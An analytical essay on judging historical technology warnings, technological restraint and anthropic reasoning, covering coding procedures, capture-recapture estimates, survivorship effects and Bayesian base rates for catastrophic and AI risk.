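Someone who gives a warning can predict an effect correctly and still be wrong about how much it matters. In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the blogger algon33 re-examines the examples that people use to mock fears of new technology, including Yann LeCun's comparison of AI fears with fears about coffee. Machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee shops did breed revolutionaries, and books did make people memorise less. On this view, the people who gave these warnings often predicted the changes correctly, but many of the dangers they expected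 did not follow, and the benefits were larger than they foresaw.

The warning about coffee houses is a good test because it survives in writing. In December 1675 Charles II complained in *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses* that tradesmen wasted their working hours there and that the customers spread "False, malicious and Scandalous Reports". The ban was to take effect on 10 January, but Marshall (2016) recounts in *London Coffe Houses* that people of all parties protested and the king recalled it on 8 January. A newsletter quoted by the scholar Markman Ellis described London as "in a mutinous condition" over the ban. By the rule used for the 88 cases, this would probably be an unregulated alarm, since the ban never came into force.

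The king was largely right that coffee houses would spread political talk. An introduction reproduced in Fordham University's *The First English Coffee-Houses, c. 1670-1675* credits them with some political importance because of how much talk they caused. People have disagreed about whether this was bad. The historian Brian Cowan quotes Roger North, a royalist who still regretted in the early 18th century that the king had failed to close them. North thought that by then "the mischief is arrived to perfection", and that treason and atheism were openly taught in some of the best-known houses. An article on History News Network describes the same widening of debate as arguably the first step towards liberal democracy.

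The stronger claim, that coffee houses destroyed the social order, is harder to support. England's first coffee houses opened in the 1650s, after a civil war and the execution of a king, so a revolution had already happened without them. Rebels did meet in coffee houses, but they might otherwise have met in taverns. A coder therefore has to ask whether the technology caused the effect as well as whether the effect occurred.

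Other warnings about coffee need separate codes. A pamphlet of 1674, supposedly by the wives of coffee drinkers, complained that drinking coffee was effeminate. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the historian Steve Pincus thinks satires like this were more likely meant to make coffee houses unpopular because people saw them as places of political unrest. The pamphlet's complaint looks silly if taken literally, but it was partly right as a disguised political warning. The 20th-century fear that coffee causes pancreatic cancer had nothing to do with politics.

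Socrates' warning about writing and memory is harder to check. algon33 is probably right that literate people recite fewer long poems than their ancestors did, although nobody measured Greek memories before and after writing spread. Most people today would say the loss was well worth it, but they grew up with books, and algon33 points out that the ancients might have thought modern life much poorer. Deciding that the warning was unimportant means judging it by the values of people whom writing helped to shape.

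The same difficulty affects the 88 cases. The study counts southern corn leaf blight as a false positive. The blight did return in 1971, as the Department of Agriculture had predicted, but it did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. The study counts acid rain as a real risk, although it reports that acid rain also did limited damage, harming certain highly sensitive forests while most forests showed no known effects. Each decision is defensible, but the codes alone don't show that both warnings were right about the effect and that the main question was its size.

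Separate codes for the effect and its importance would make this clear:

| Warning | Did the predicted effect happen? | Was it as bad as the warning implied? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing would weaken memory | Probably | Not by most people's values today |
| Coffee houses would spread sedition | Largely | People disagreed |
| Corn blight would return and ruin the 1971 harvest | It returned | No |
| Swine flu would cause an epidemic in 1976–77 | No | Does not apply |
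| The MMR vaccine would cause autism | No | Does not apply |

Someone could list all five warnings as false alarms to argue that people always panic, or count three of them as having come true to argue the reverse. The second column matters much less for a warning of human extinction, because hardly anyone thinks extinction could be good on balance. Past warnings about habits and morals are therefore poor precedents for extinction warnings, even when they are coded carefully.

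### A procedure for coding warnings

Researchers should write the rule for judging warnings before they look at the cases they will count. It should specify what counts as a warning, how strong the evidence must be, and which category takes priority if a case fits two. They can test and revise the rule on a few practice cases, but should not change it after that. For each warning, they should record the original wording, including the predicted effect, its size, any deadline, and whether the warning applied only if nobody acted. If someone acted, researchers should look at what happened in places where nobody did. This is possible for the 1976 swine flu warning because swine flu was absent worldwide, including in places that took no action. They should also record any stated probability, because a person who gives an epidemic a 10 percent chance is not wrong just because it fails to appear.

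A case set needs a separate code for whether a warning was reasonable when it was made. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the swine flu programme was an overreaction, given what scientists knew in 1976, so the case can be coded as both a false alarm and a sensible decision.

The coders should not know whose argument a case helps. This is difficult when the people who care enough to do the coding already have a position. For example, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, went on to re-examine cases that others had described as risk-risk trade-offs, and Graham and Wiener (2008) replied in *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs*. Graham had earlier supplied examples for three of the 88 cases. An organiser could remove the name of whoever nominated each case, mix cases from optimists' and pessimists' lists, and give them to coders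 who don't know what the count is for. Coders will still recognise cases such as saccharin, but they won't know which answer the organiser wants.

Two people should code every case independently and report how often they agreed. Simple agreement can be misleading when one category is rare. Suppose two coders each label 5 of 100 warnings as false alarms, but only 1 warning is on both lists. They agree on that one and on the 91 that neither chose, so their agreement is 92 percent. Yet if each had picked 5 warnings at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5 percent. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

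kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the coders had shared 4 of their 5 choices, simple agreement would rise only from 92 to 98 percent, but kappa would rise to 0.79. Researchers should also publish both sets of codes as they stood before the coders discussed their differences, so that readers can see which cases they disagreed on. High agreement does not make a rule good, because two coders could apply the standards that Cox criticised and agree on every case.

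Finally, researchers should keep "unresolved" as a separate category. They can then report the share of false alarms as a range, counting none of the unresolved warnings as false at the low end and all of them at the high end. For the 88 cases, under the study's definition, the share runs from 5 to 41 percent. Further evidence can narrow this range, so researchers should date each code. For example, a careful coder in 1977 would have had to classify the saccharin warning as unresolved.

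## Technologies that were never built

The claim that people always end up building a tempting technology implies that nobody could hold back a dangerous AI for long. This claim is hard to test because a decision not to build something may leave only a memo in a closed archive, or no record at all, whereas a past warning at least leaves a text that researchers can code.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote *The future of AI is already written* for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of technology, and that efforts to stop a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". As evidence, they point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France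 each found the process that smelters now use for aluminium, and in 1876 lawyers for two rival inventors filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day.

Double discoveries are good evidence that an invention did not depend on one person. But every example is something that somebody invented. If a hundred other ideas had been just as feasible in 1886 and nobody had pursued them, the list of double discoveries would look the same.

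Barnett and his co-authors also discuss two apparent exceptions. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could replace it, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, so one generation without it shows little. Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that this makes the claim unfalsifiable, because its supporters can say that any technology nobody developed was not decisive. Each exclusion is reasonable in itself, but Barnett and his co-authors made them knowing what people had and had not built. A fairer test would ask judges to rate how large and how quick the advantage of each proposed technology looked at the time, without telling them what became of it.

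The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises a more cautious version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological effort does not cease. No list of unbuilt technologies could refute this, since somebody might still build them. But it is compatible with a delay of a century or more, which may be all that someone worried about AI wants.

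### Why restraint is easy to miss

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often states and companies have held back. People remember new weapons and failed arms treaties more easily than weapons that nobody built. Some abandoned projects also left no public record, which adds survivorship bias to the problem of poor memory. Even when a record exists, people may misread it by assuming that the technology could never have worked, since otherwise the government would have raced to build it.

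One of Maas's examples is the radiological weapon, which would have spread radioactive "death dust" over an area. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up the idea. Maas's *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a version of the same essay, adds that they did so even though an attempt to ban such weapons by treaty had failed. Another example is a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to build, but which was never built. Its yield would have been about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

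Maas also reports that governments began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This is the most useful of the three examples because it has a denominator. About ten countries have nuclear weapons today, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, so roughly 70 percent of the programmes did not lead to a lasting arsenal. The true share may be higher, since the count is most likely to miss governments that briefly considered a bomb and dropped the idea.

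However, that 70 percent is the rate at which countries held back, while the claim that tempting technologies always get built is about whether anyone builds them. By that standard, nuclear weapons support the claim. For AI, having seven in ten developers hold back would help a great deal if the danger grows with the number of developers, but it may not help at all if a single system could cause a global disaster.

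Missing records can also make restraint look more common than it was. The Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons but kept developing them in secret. A list of abandoned weapons compiled in 1980 would probably have included the Soviet biological programme.

### Bans that had already ended

The writer Kevin Kelly used a different case set to argue that restraint does not last. For *The Futility of Prohibition* (The Technium, 2006), he looked for every official ban on a technology by a nation, culture or religious group in the previous 1,000 years and found about 40. He concluded that bans are rare, only postpone a technology, and have become shorter as technology has sped up.

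The evidence for the last point is a chart of how long bans lasted. It leaves out every ban still in force, and those are the cases most likely to contradict him. Leaving them out would also make later bans look shorter even if ban lengths had not changed. A ban that began in 1700 could appear on the chart whether it lasted 10 years or 300, but one that began in 1990 could appear only if it ended within 16 years.

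Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They keep those patients in the analysis and record that each survived at least as long as they were observed. Kelly could have treated bans the same way, counting a 1950 ban still in force in 2006 as lasting at least 56 years.

The recorded length of a ban depends on how it is coded. Kelly says the shoguns' ban on guns in Japan lasted a century, while Maas says 250 years. Because Kelly counted only official bans, his set also leaves out technologies that people gave up without an official ban, such as Teller's bomb.

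### Technologies that were not worth building

Nobody has built most physically possible machines, but Grace (2022) observed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that many of them have no value to anyone. A list of unbuilt technologies is evidence against the inevitability of building a technology only if those on the list were tempting to build.

People who collect cases of technological restraint are as prone to nomination bias as anyone else, because a cancelled project can look like restraint when the reason for its cancellation is unknown. In forum comments, Maas described a list of about 160 candidate cases with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was, and said that many still needed much more investigation. Maas accepts that in some cases people dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant.

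Two of the examples above may belong in that group. The three countries that gave up radiological weapons all had nuclear ones, so they may have lost little. It is also unclear who would have wanted a 10-gigaton bomb when much smaller ones could destroy any city. Project Westford, an American plan to reflect radio signals off a belt of copper needles in space, is a doubtful case for a different reason. The United States put the needles into orbit in 1963, so it gave the technology up only after trying it. By then, communications satellites offered a better way to do the same job.

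Other cases on Maas's list are delays that nobody chose. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed that it was possible. In England, inventors and investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. These cases count against the idea that people develop every technology as soon as they can, but they are weak evidence about whether people can resist a benefit they know about.

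The reason for a decision can be hard to establish, even in a familiar case. Electric cars had about the same share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to a cultural preference for petrol cars, which seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. A reader, Gietelink Oldenziel, doubted this because the energy density of batteries had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. If the batteries of the 1900s were that much worse, buyers had a good practical reason to choose petrol, and the case is not an example of restraint.

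### Three resisted temptations

AI Impacts tried to solve this problem with a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but chose not to pursue it because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect them. This excludes, for example, a company that cancels a product because it would lose money.

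Researchers at AI Impacts searched for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work, and then picked promising ones to study. The definition removes many of the useless technologies, but the researchers still nominated the cases and chose them for their outcome. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that they had investigated by October 2023 and 11 plausible ones that they had not, including airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans. The table gives their rough estimates for the three.

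| Technology | Who held back | Value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, especially after accidents |
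| Human challenge trials of vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | Boards are blamed for approving a harmful trial but not for blocking a useful one |

AI Impacts' geoengineering study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight would cost $1–10 billion a year. Before 2006, scientists avoided writing about the idea, and only one or two papers appeared each year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 appeared each year. Two groups had tried to run outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither experiment took place. The study concludes that large countries will not use the method without such tests, so opponents could prevent its use by preventing research.

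The trillions in the table are benefits to the whole world. A large country acting alone would gain only around $10 billion a year, which is still a lot of money but a much weaker temptation. The same problem affects the other two cases. Many of the benefits of nuclear power are improvements in public health that no power company can charge for, and it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from an earlier vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this uncertainty about who could capture the value as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Its author expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make AI harder to resist.

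Only one of the three technologies is unbuilt. Many countries run nuclear power stations, and between 1970 and 2018 researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials, in which they deliberately infected volunteers. In both cases, people used a technology less than they could have. That does not contradict Barnett and his co-authors, who accept that governments can delay or regulate a technology. But slower use can also slow development. The cost of nuclear plants was falling as countries built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply.

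Geoengineering is a better counterexample, but perhaps a temporary one. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments in cooling the climate. A tempting technology that no one has built yet should count like a ban still in force, as restraint that has lasted at least this long.

### A list of resistance to AI

A more recent collection, the journalist Karen Hao's AI Resist List, records acts of resistance to the AI industry. Hao launched it in May 2026 with roughly 30 examples, according to her announcement, quoted in *Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (spitevillage, 2026). The examples include a lawsuit over a planned data centre in New Mexico and a Japanese union's petition to make IBM disclose the data behind an AI system that helped set wages. Few of them are decisions to leave a technology unbuilt, so the list does not directly test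 the inevitability claim.

The home page of *The AI Resist List* describes its examples as a sample selected to show different approaches, not a comprehensive list. Molnar, who works at one of the organisations behind the project, explains in *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (2026) that the team contacted every initiative before publication and included only those that agreed. The one exception was a person the team could not reach, whose case a lawsuit had documented in detail.

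Asking for consent protects people who may be at risk, but it also affects which cases are included. A campaign that collapsed may have nobody left to give consent, and one that faces serious threats may refuse. The list is evidence that people resist AI in many countries and many ways, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they succeed, and Molnar does not claim that it can.

### Estimating the cases that nobody listed

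If two people collect cases independently, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many cases both missed. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

For two lists with n₁ and n₂ cases, of which m are on both, the estimated total is:

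N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Suppose one researcher lists 160 abandoned technologies and another lists 40, with 20 on both lists. (The numbers are invented, except that 160 is the length of Maas's list.) Half of the second list is also on the first, so the first list probably contains about half of all the cases, and the total is about 320 (160 × 40 / 20). Together the lists contain 180 different technologies, which leaves about 140 that neither researcher found.

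The simple formula tends to give too high a figure when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when there is none. Chapman's correction reduces this problem:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Here it gives 161 × 41 / 21 − 1, or about 313. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 228 to 399, so even under ideal conditions two lists of this size give only a rough estimate of the total.

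Real lists seldom meet the conditions. The researchers have to recognise the same case under different names, such as "death dust" and "radiological weapons". If they overlooked 4 of the 20 matches, the simple estimate would rise from 320 to 400. They also have to work independently. If the second researcher had borrowed cases from the first list, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. Maas and AI Impacts probably drew on much of the same literature, and both include Project Excalibur, an American plan for a space-based missile defence, so their collections would not suit this method.

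Even researchers who never communicate tend to think of the same famous cases. The next table shows how the same two lists could come from a much larger population.

| | Famous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned technologies | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| On the first list | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| On the second list | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On both lists | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The totals for the two lists and their overlap are unchanged, so the formula still gives 320, less than half of the true 680. Most of the overlap consists of famous cases, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each group separately would give the right answer, 40 famous cases and 640 obscure ones. But the researchers would need a way to measure fame, and the estimate for obscure cases would depend on only four matches. With Chapman's correction, the confidence interval for that estimate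 would run from about 170 to 910.

Statisticians have applied the method to deaths in armed conflicts, where survivors and different organisations often keep separate records. In *How Many Peruvians Have Died?* (2003), Patrick Ball and colleagues used it for Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was investigating the violence of 1980 to 2000 between the state and the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group. They compared the commission's testimonies with records from the national ombudsman and from human rights and other organisations. These sources listed about 25,000 people who had been killed or disappeared. From the overlaps, the team estimated a total of 69,280, with a 95 percent interval of 61,007 to 77,552.

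Organisations other than the commission had recorded relatively few killings by the Shining Path, so the sources overlapped little and the statisticians had to estimate those deaths indirectly. Silvio Rendon reanalysed the data in *Capturing Correctly* (2019) and estimated a total of about 48,000 deaths. He also found that the state had killed more people than the Shining Path, the reverse of the commission's finding. Ball and Daniel Manrique-Vallier, another statistician, published a rebuttal. The dispute was over three sets of records that investigators had compiled with great care, and lists of abandoned technologies are much less thorough.

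Capture-recapture also cannot account for cases that had no chance of being on either list. If another 1,000 technologies had left no record, the two lists would still have 160 and 40 cases with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be about 313. Most people killed in Peru had relatives or neighbours who could testify years later, but nobody else can testify about a dangerous machine that an engineer thought of and kept secret.

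Even a reliable total would not show how often people resist temptation. If half of the estimated 313 were merely bad ideas, about 157 cases of restraint would remain. To calculate a rate, a researcher would also need to know how many equally tempting technologies people built. If they built 300, they held back about a third of the time, but if they built 3,000, they held back only about 5 percent of the time.

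## Catastrophes that leave no one to record them

Unlike a dangerous machine that an engineer chose to keep secret, a human extinction would be missing from the record because nobody would be left to write it down. This complicates a common argument against worrying about AI, which is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong.

The Palladium essay makes a qualified version of this argument. It goes through a century of feared catastrophes, including war with ever deadlier weapons, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and now AI, and observes that civilisation has survived them all so far. It says that intellectuals describe a danger that is possible in principle, popularisers then announce that it will arrive within a decade or two, and the public loses interest after 20 or 30 years. But it recommends judging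 each prediction on its technical merits, so it doesn't treat earlier failed predictions as proof that AI is safe.

Some of the failed predictions are ordinary evidence. In a 1932 debate on disarmament, the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. If he had been right, historians on other continents could have recorded the destruction. Predictions of human extinction are different, because anyone able to check one will find that it failed.

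Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 1 percent chance of extinction per century. After ten centuries, about 904 of them still have historians. If the chance is 50 percent per century, only about one does. In both cases, every surviving historian reports that no extinction has ever happened and that every past prediction of one was wrong. We therefore can't use a list of failed predictions to tell the two cases apart, even though the risk per century is fifty times higher in one than in the other. The number of surviving planets does differ, but researchers disagree about whether people on one of those planets can learn anything about the risk from their own survival.

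### The anthropic shadow

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because some outcomes would have left no observer to collect the data. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applied the idea to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The anthropic shadow is the range of catastrophes that people could not find in their own past because such catastrophes would have prevented those people from existing.

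Their simplest model uses two probabilities. P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. In their example, the catastrophe is an eruption, P is 0.5, and Q is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets with people, or 9 percent, therefore have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 50 percent, 5.5 times as high.

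This is the odds formula for nomination bias again, with r equal to Q. A planet that had an eruption is a tenth as likely to have historians as one that did not, so the odds of an eruption fall from 500:500 in the population to 50:500 in the surviving records. The ratio of the true chance to the share among survivors is:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Surviving planets with one in their past, if P = 50% | True chance divided by this share |
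|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.7% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 47.4% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 50.5 |
| 0% | 0% | No limit |

The effect is large only for catastrophes that usually kill everyone. A plague that kills a third of humanity leaves plenty of people to write about it, so Q is practically 1 and the shadow hides almost no such plagues. If they were common, the shadow couldn't explain why history contains so few.

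Ćirković and colleagues add two more conditions. The frequency of the hazard must be uncertain, and people must be estimating it mainly from records on Earth. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole from what they know about nearby stars, so the shadow hardly affects that estimate.

Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events that nobody could survive, and they apply this to the safety of particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees argued that laboratory collisions could not trigger the collapse of empty space into a different state, which would destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and the Moon with more energy for about 4.5 billion years. By the reasoning of Ćirković and colleagues, this record is not reassuring, since anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet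 that has not been destroyed.

### Whether survival is evidence of safety

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it is the wrong calculation for drawing conclusions from a geological record. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors would see if the true chance were 50 percent. Someone looking at the record needs to know how likely different true chances are, given what it contains.

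Suppose a planet is either violent, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period, or quiet, with a 1 in 11 chance. On both types, nine eruptions in ten kill everyone. After 11 periods, the people on one planet find a single eruption in their past, a frequency of 1 in 11. The table shows what would happen to a million planets of each type.

| | Violent planets | Quiet planets |
|---|---|---|
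| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 1,393 | 391,035 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption in the record | 537 | 38,554 |

Survivors on a violent planet should expect to find a single eruption in their record. About 39 percent of them find exactly one, compared with 10 percent of survivors on quiet planets, so among survivors this record favours the violent type by almost 4 to 1. Ćirković and colleagues describe this effect. But a quiet planet was 281 times as likely to have any survivors. Together, these facts favour a quiet planet by 38,554 to 537, or about 72 to 1. Thomas shows that in a long record the two effects cancel, so people should expect the true rate to be close to the rate they observe.

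Thomas compares this with an ordinary case of survivorship bias. A researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has died of a heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it. Whether humanity's survival is good evidence that the risk is low depends on which of these groups humanity resembles.

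Thomas argues for the second by imagining a Martian called Jill, who lives on a planet with no risk of extinction and studies the Earth from a distance. Jill could have found the Earth dead, so she can count its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything that Jill knows. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact has any bearing on volcanoes. So if Jill should conclude that the Earth is fairly quiet, Jack should too.

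### What each side assumes

The answer may depend on how many worlds exist. Suppose there are a million planets, either all violent or all quiet. Someone who reasons as if drawn at random from the survivors who actually exist would not treat the existence of survivors as evidence, because there were practically guaranteed to be some either way. They would compare 39 percent with 10 percent and conclude, by almost 4 to 1, that the planets are violent.

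Another rule, the self-indication assumption, treats a person's existence as evidence for theories under which more people exist. It compares the numbers of planets in the last row of the table, assuming they have similar populations, and gives 72 to 1 in favour of quiet planets again. Thomas prefers to avoid both rules. He thinks people should match their beliefs to the known chances in normal situations, however the events affect the number of observers, but he expects this view to be controversial.

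Other authors argue that how strongly survival indicates low risk depends on how many worlds there are. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that survival is evidence of low risk "at least in the one world case". *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* argues that if alternative versions of Earth exist, surviving the nuclear age is weaker evidence that the world was fairly stable. Neither position is absurd, but the second relies on worlds that nobody has observed.

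*Anthropically Blind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that shadow reasoning is inconsistent. If someone continued to exist as an observer after dying but couldn't do anything, the effect on the world would be the same as if they were simply dead, a principle the post calls "ghosts are as good as gone". The person's best decisions before death should therefore be the same in both cases. Yet shadow reasoning would apply only to the ordinary death, since the ghost leaves an observer in every outcome. A method that leads to different decisions in two situations with the same options and payoffs must be wrong in at least one of them.

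A reader who defended the anthropic shadow replied with the example of a game of Russian roulette in which the player does not know how many chambers the revolver has. They thought that surviving the first round teaches the player almost nothing useful, because only survivors can use the information.

A numerical version of this game shows the inconsistency. Suppose the revolver is equally likely to have 2 chambers or 6, and the player spins the cylinder before each round. The prize justifies a second round only if the chance of surviving it is at least 70 percent. Out of 720 such players, 180 of the 360 with a 2-chamber revolver survive the first round, as do 300 of the 360 with a 6-chamber one. If all 480 survivors play again, 340 (71 percent) will live, so a player planning ahead would decide to continue. But a survivor who ignored the first round would still think the two revolvers equally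 likely, put the chance at 67 percent, and stop, abandoning a sensible plan without having learned anything unexpected.

This objection assumes that beliefs should guide decisions and that only outcomes matter. Someone who rejected those assumptions could still defend the shadow, but it would then be little help in deciding how much to spend on preventing disasters. Thomas's argument seems stronger for a single world, but with many worlds the disagreement depends on unsettled questions about how people should reason about their own place among them.

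Even if survival is evidence of low risk, the strength of that evidence depends on how long people have survived. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If those weapons carried a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving this long would be 45 percent. At a risk of 0.01 percent, it would be 99 percent. Survival is therefore only 2.2 times as likely under the lower risk, which should hardly change the mind of a reader who was already worried.

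Humans have a much longer record of surviving natural dangers. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall based on about 200,000 years of human survival. That record favours an annual natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of about 1 in 14,000 by roughly a million to one, but it doesn't measure the risk from a technology that appeared last year.

Tegmark and Bostrom's method avoids the dispute by estimating the rate of events like the collapse of empty space from the date the Earth formed. If such events were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, because these had more time to produce observers before disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 95 percent confidence that such events happen no more than once every 2.5 billion years on average. By Thomas's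 calculation, counting survival as evidence gives a limit of once every 4.5 billion years. The two limits differ by less than a factor of two, so for this risk the choice of method matters much less than one might expect from the philosophical argument.

### Disasters with survivors

A researcher can avoid most of the problem by studying disasters that killed many people but left others to record them. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (Steinhardt, 2023) combines Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour. The result contains 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of the people then alive. Only 17 killed at least 1 percent in less than a decade: 8 famines, 5 wars and 4 epidemics.

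Eleven of the 17 happened after 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year. Among disasters of at least this size, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so a disaster ten times as deadly was about a tenth as common. Steinhardt therefore estimated that disasters killing 10 percent of humanity happen at a rate of 0.2 percent a year, which gives a 5 percent chance of one in the next 25 years.

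If the other six events all fell in the 1,500 years before 1500, the recorded rate rose from one every 250 years to one every 48 years after 1500. Steinhardt thinks reporting bias is very likely, because recorded disasters of every type increase in the 1500s and the 1900s, including famines, which better technology should have made rarer. The list also counts the Taiping Rebellion twice, once as a war and once as a famine. Historians can remove duplicates and look for missing famines in tax records, but they can't do the same for human extinction, because no one would have survived to look.

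The estimate becomes unreliable when extended from recorded disasters to extinction. If the pattern held up to a death rate of 100 percent, humanity would face an extinction-level event about once every 5,000 years. A species with that risk would have practically no chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the pattern probably breaks down somewhere before extinction. But this reasoning uses survival as evidence, so someone who fully accepted the anthropic shadow could not rely on it.

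Steinhardt also notes that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe by the 1 percent definition. Steinhardt takes this as a reason to worry less about new technologies in general, but still expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5 percent chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. The record is less reassuring if few of those technologies could have caused a catastrophe.

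### Estimating a rate from no cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to estimate from a record like this how likely a threatening invention is to cause human extinction, given that no earlier one has. He used this as one of several starting points for estimating the risk from AI.

Dividing zero extinctions by the number of inventions gives a risk of zero, which is far too confident. The usual solution is to begin with a prior, a spread of beliefs about the risk before looking at the record, and then update it. A Beta(a, b) prior works as if the researcher had already seen *a* extinctions and *b* harmless inventions. After n real inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is:

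a / (a + b + n)

Freitas-Groff used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a common choice for claiming little prior knowledge. The estimate is then 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of inventions, which he writes as 1/(2 + 2n). His lowest figure for extinction within 50 years of an invention is 0.61 percent, which implies that n was 81, since 0.5/82 is 0.0061.

Freitas-Groff also calculated that the risk per invention would have to be above 5.53 percent for the chance of no extinction to fall below 1 percent. This confirms the count of 81 inventions, because if each had carried a 5.53 percent risk, the chance that none caused extinction would be almost exactly 1 percent. This upper limit doesn't require a prior, but it does require treating survival as evidence.

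Freitas-Groff took the 81 inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, picking those for which he could construct a story about how they might risk a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. The timeline made the search less dependent on memory, but whether an invention counted still depended on one person's imagination, and small changes to the rule had large effects on the estimate. When he grouped the inventions into distinct categories, the estimate was 5 percent, which implies 9 categories. A third definition, based on the share of emerging technologies for which people make plausible claims of extinction risk, gave 6.3 percent, equivalent to about 7 past inventions.

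The table shows how the estimate changes with the count and the prior. Beta(1, 1) treats every level of risk as equally likely at the start. Beta(0.01, 0.99) starts from an expected risk of 1 percent.

| Threatening inventions, with no extinctions | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 17% | 25% | 0.33% |
| 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 0.13% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 0.10% |
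| 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 0.012% |
| 500 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.002% |

The first and last priors differ by a factor of 50 in every row. Adding more cases without an extinction never reduces that ratio, so two people who start with these priors can agree on every historical fact and still disagree by a factor of 50. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the prior. He suggests treating the result as something like an upper bound, because it leaves out other information, such as how long humans have existed.

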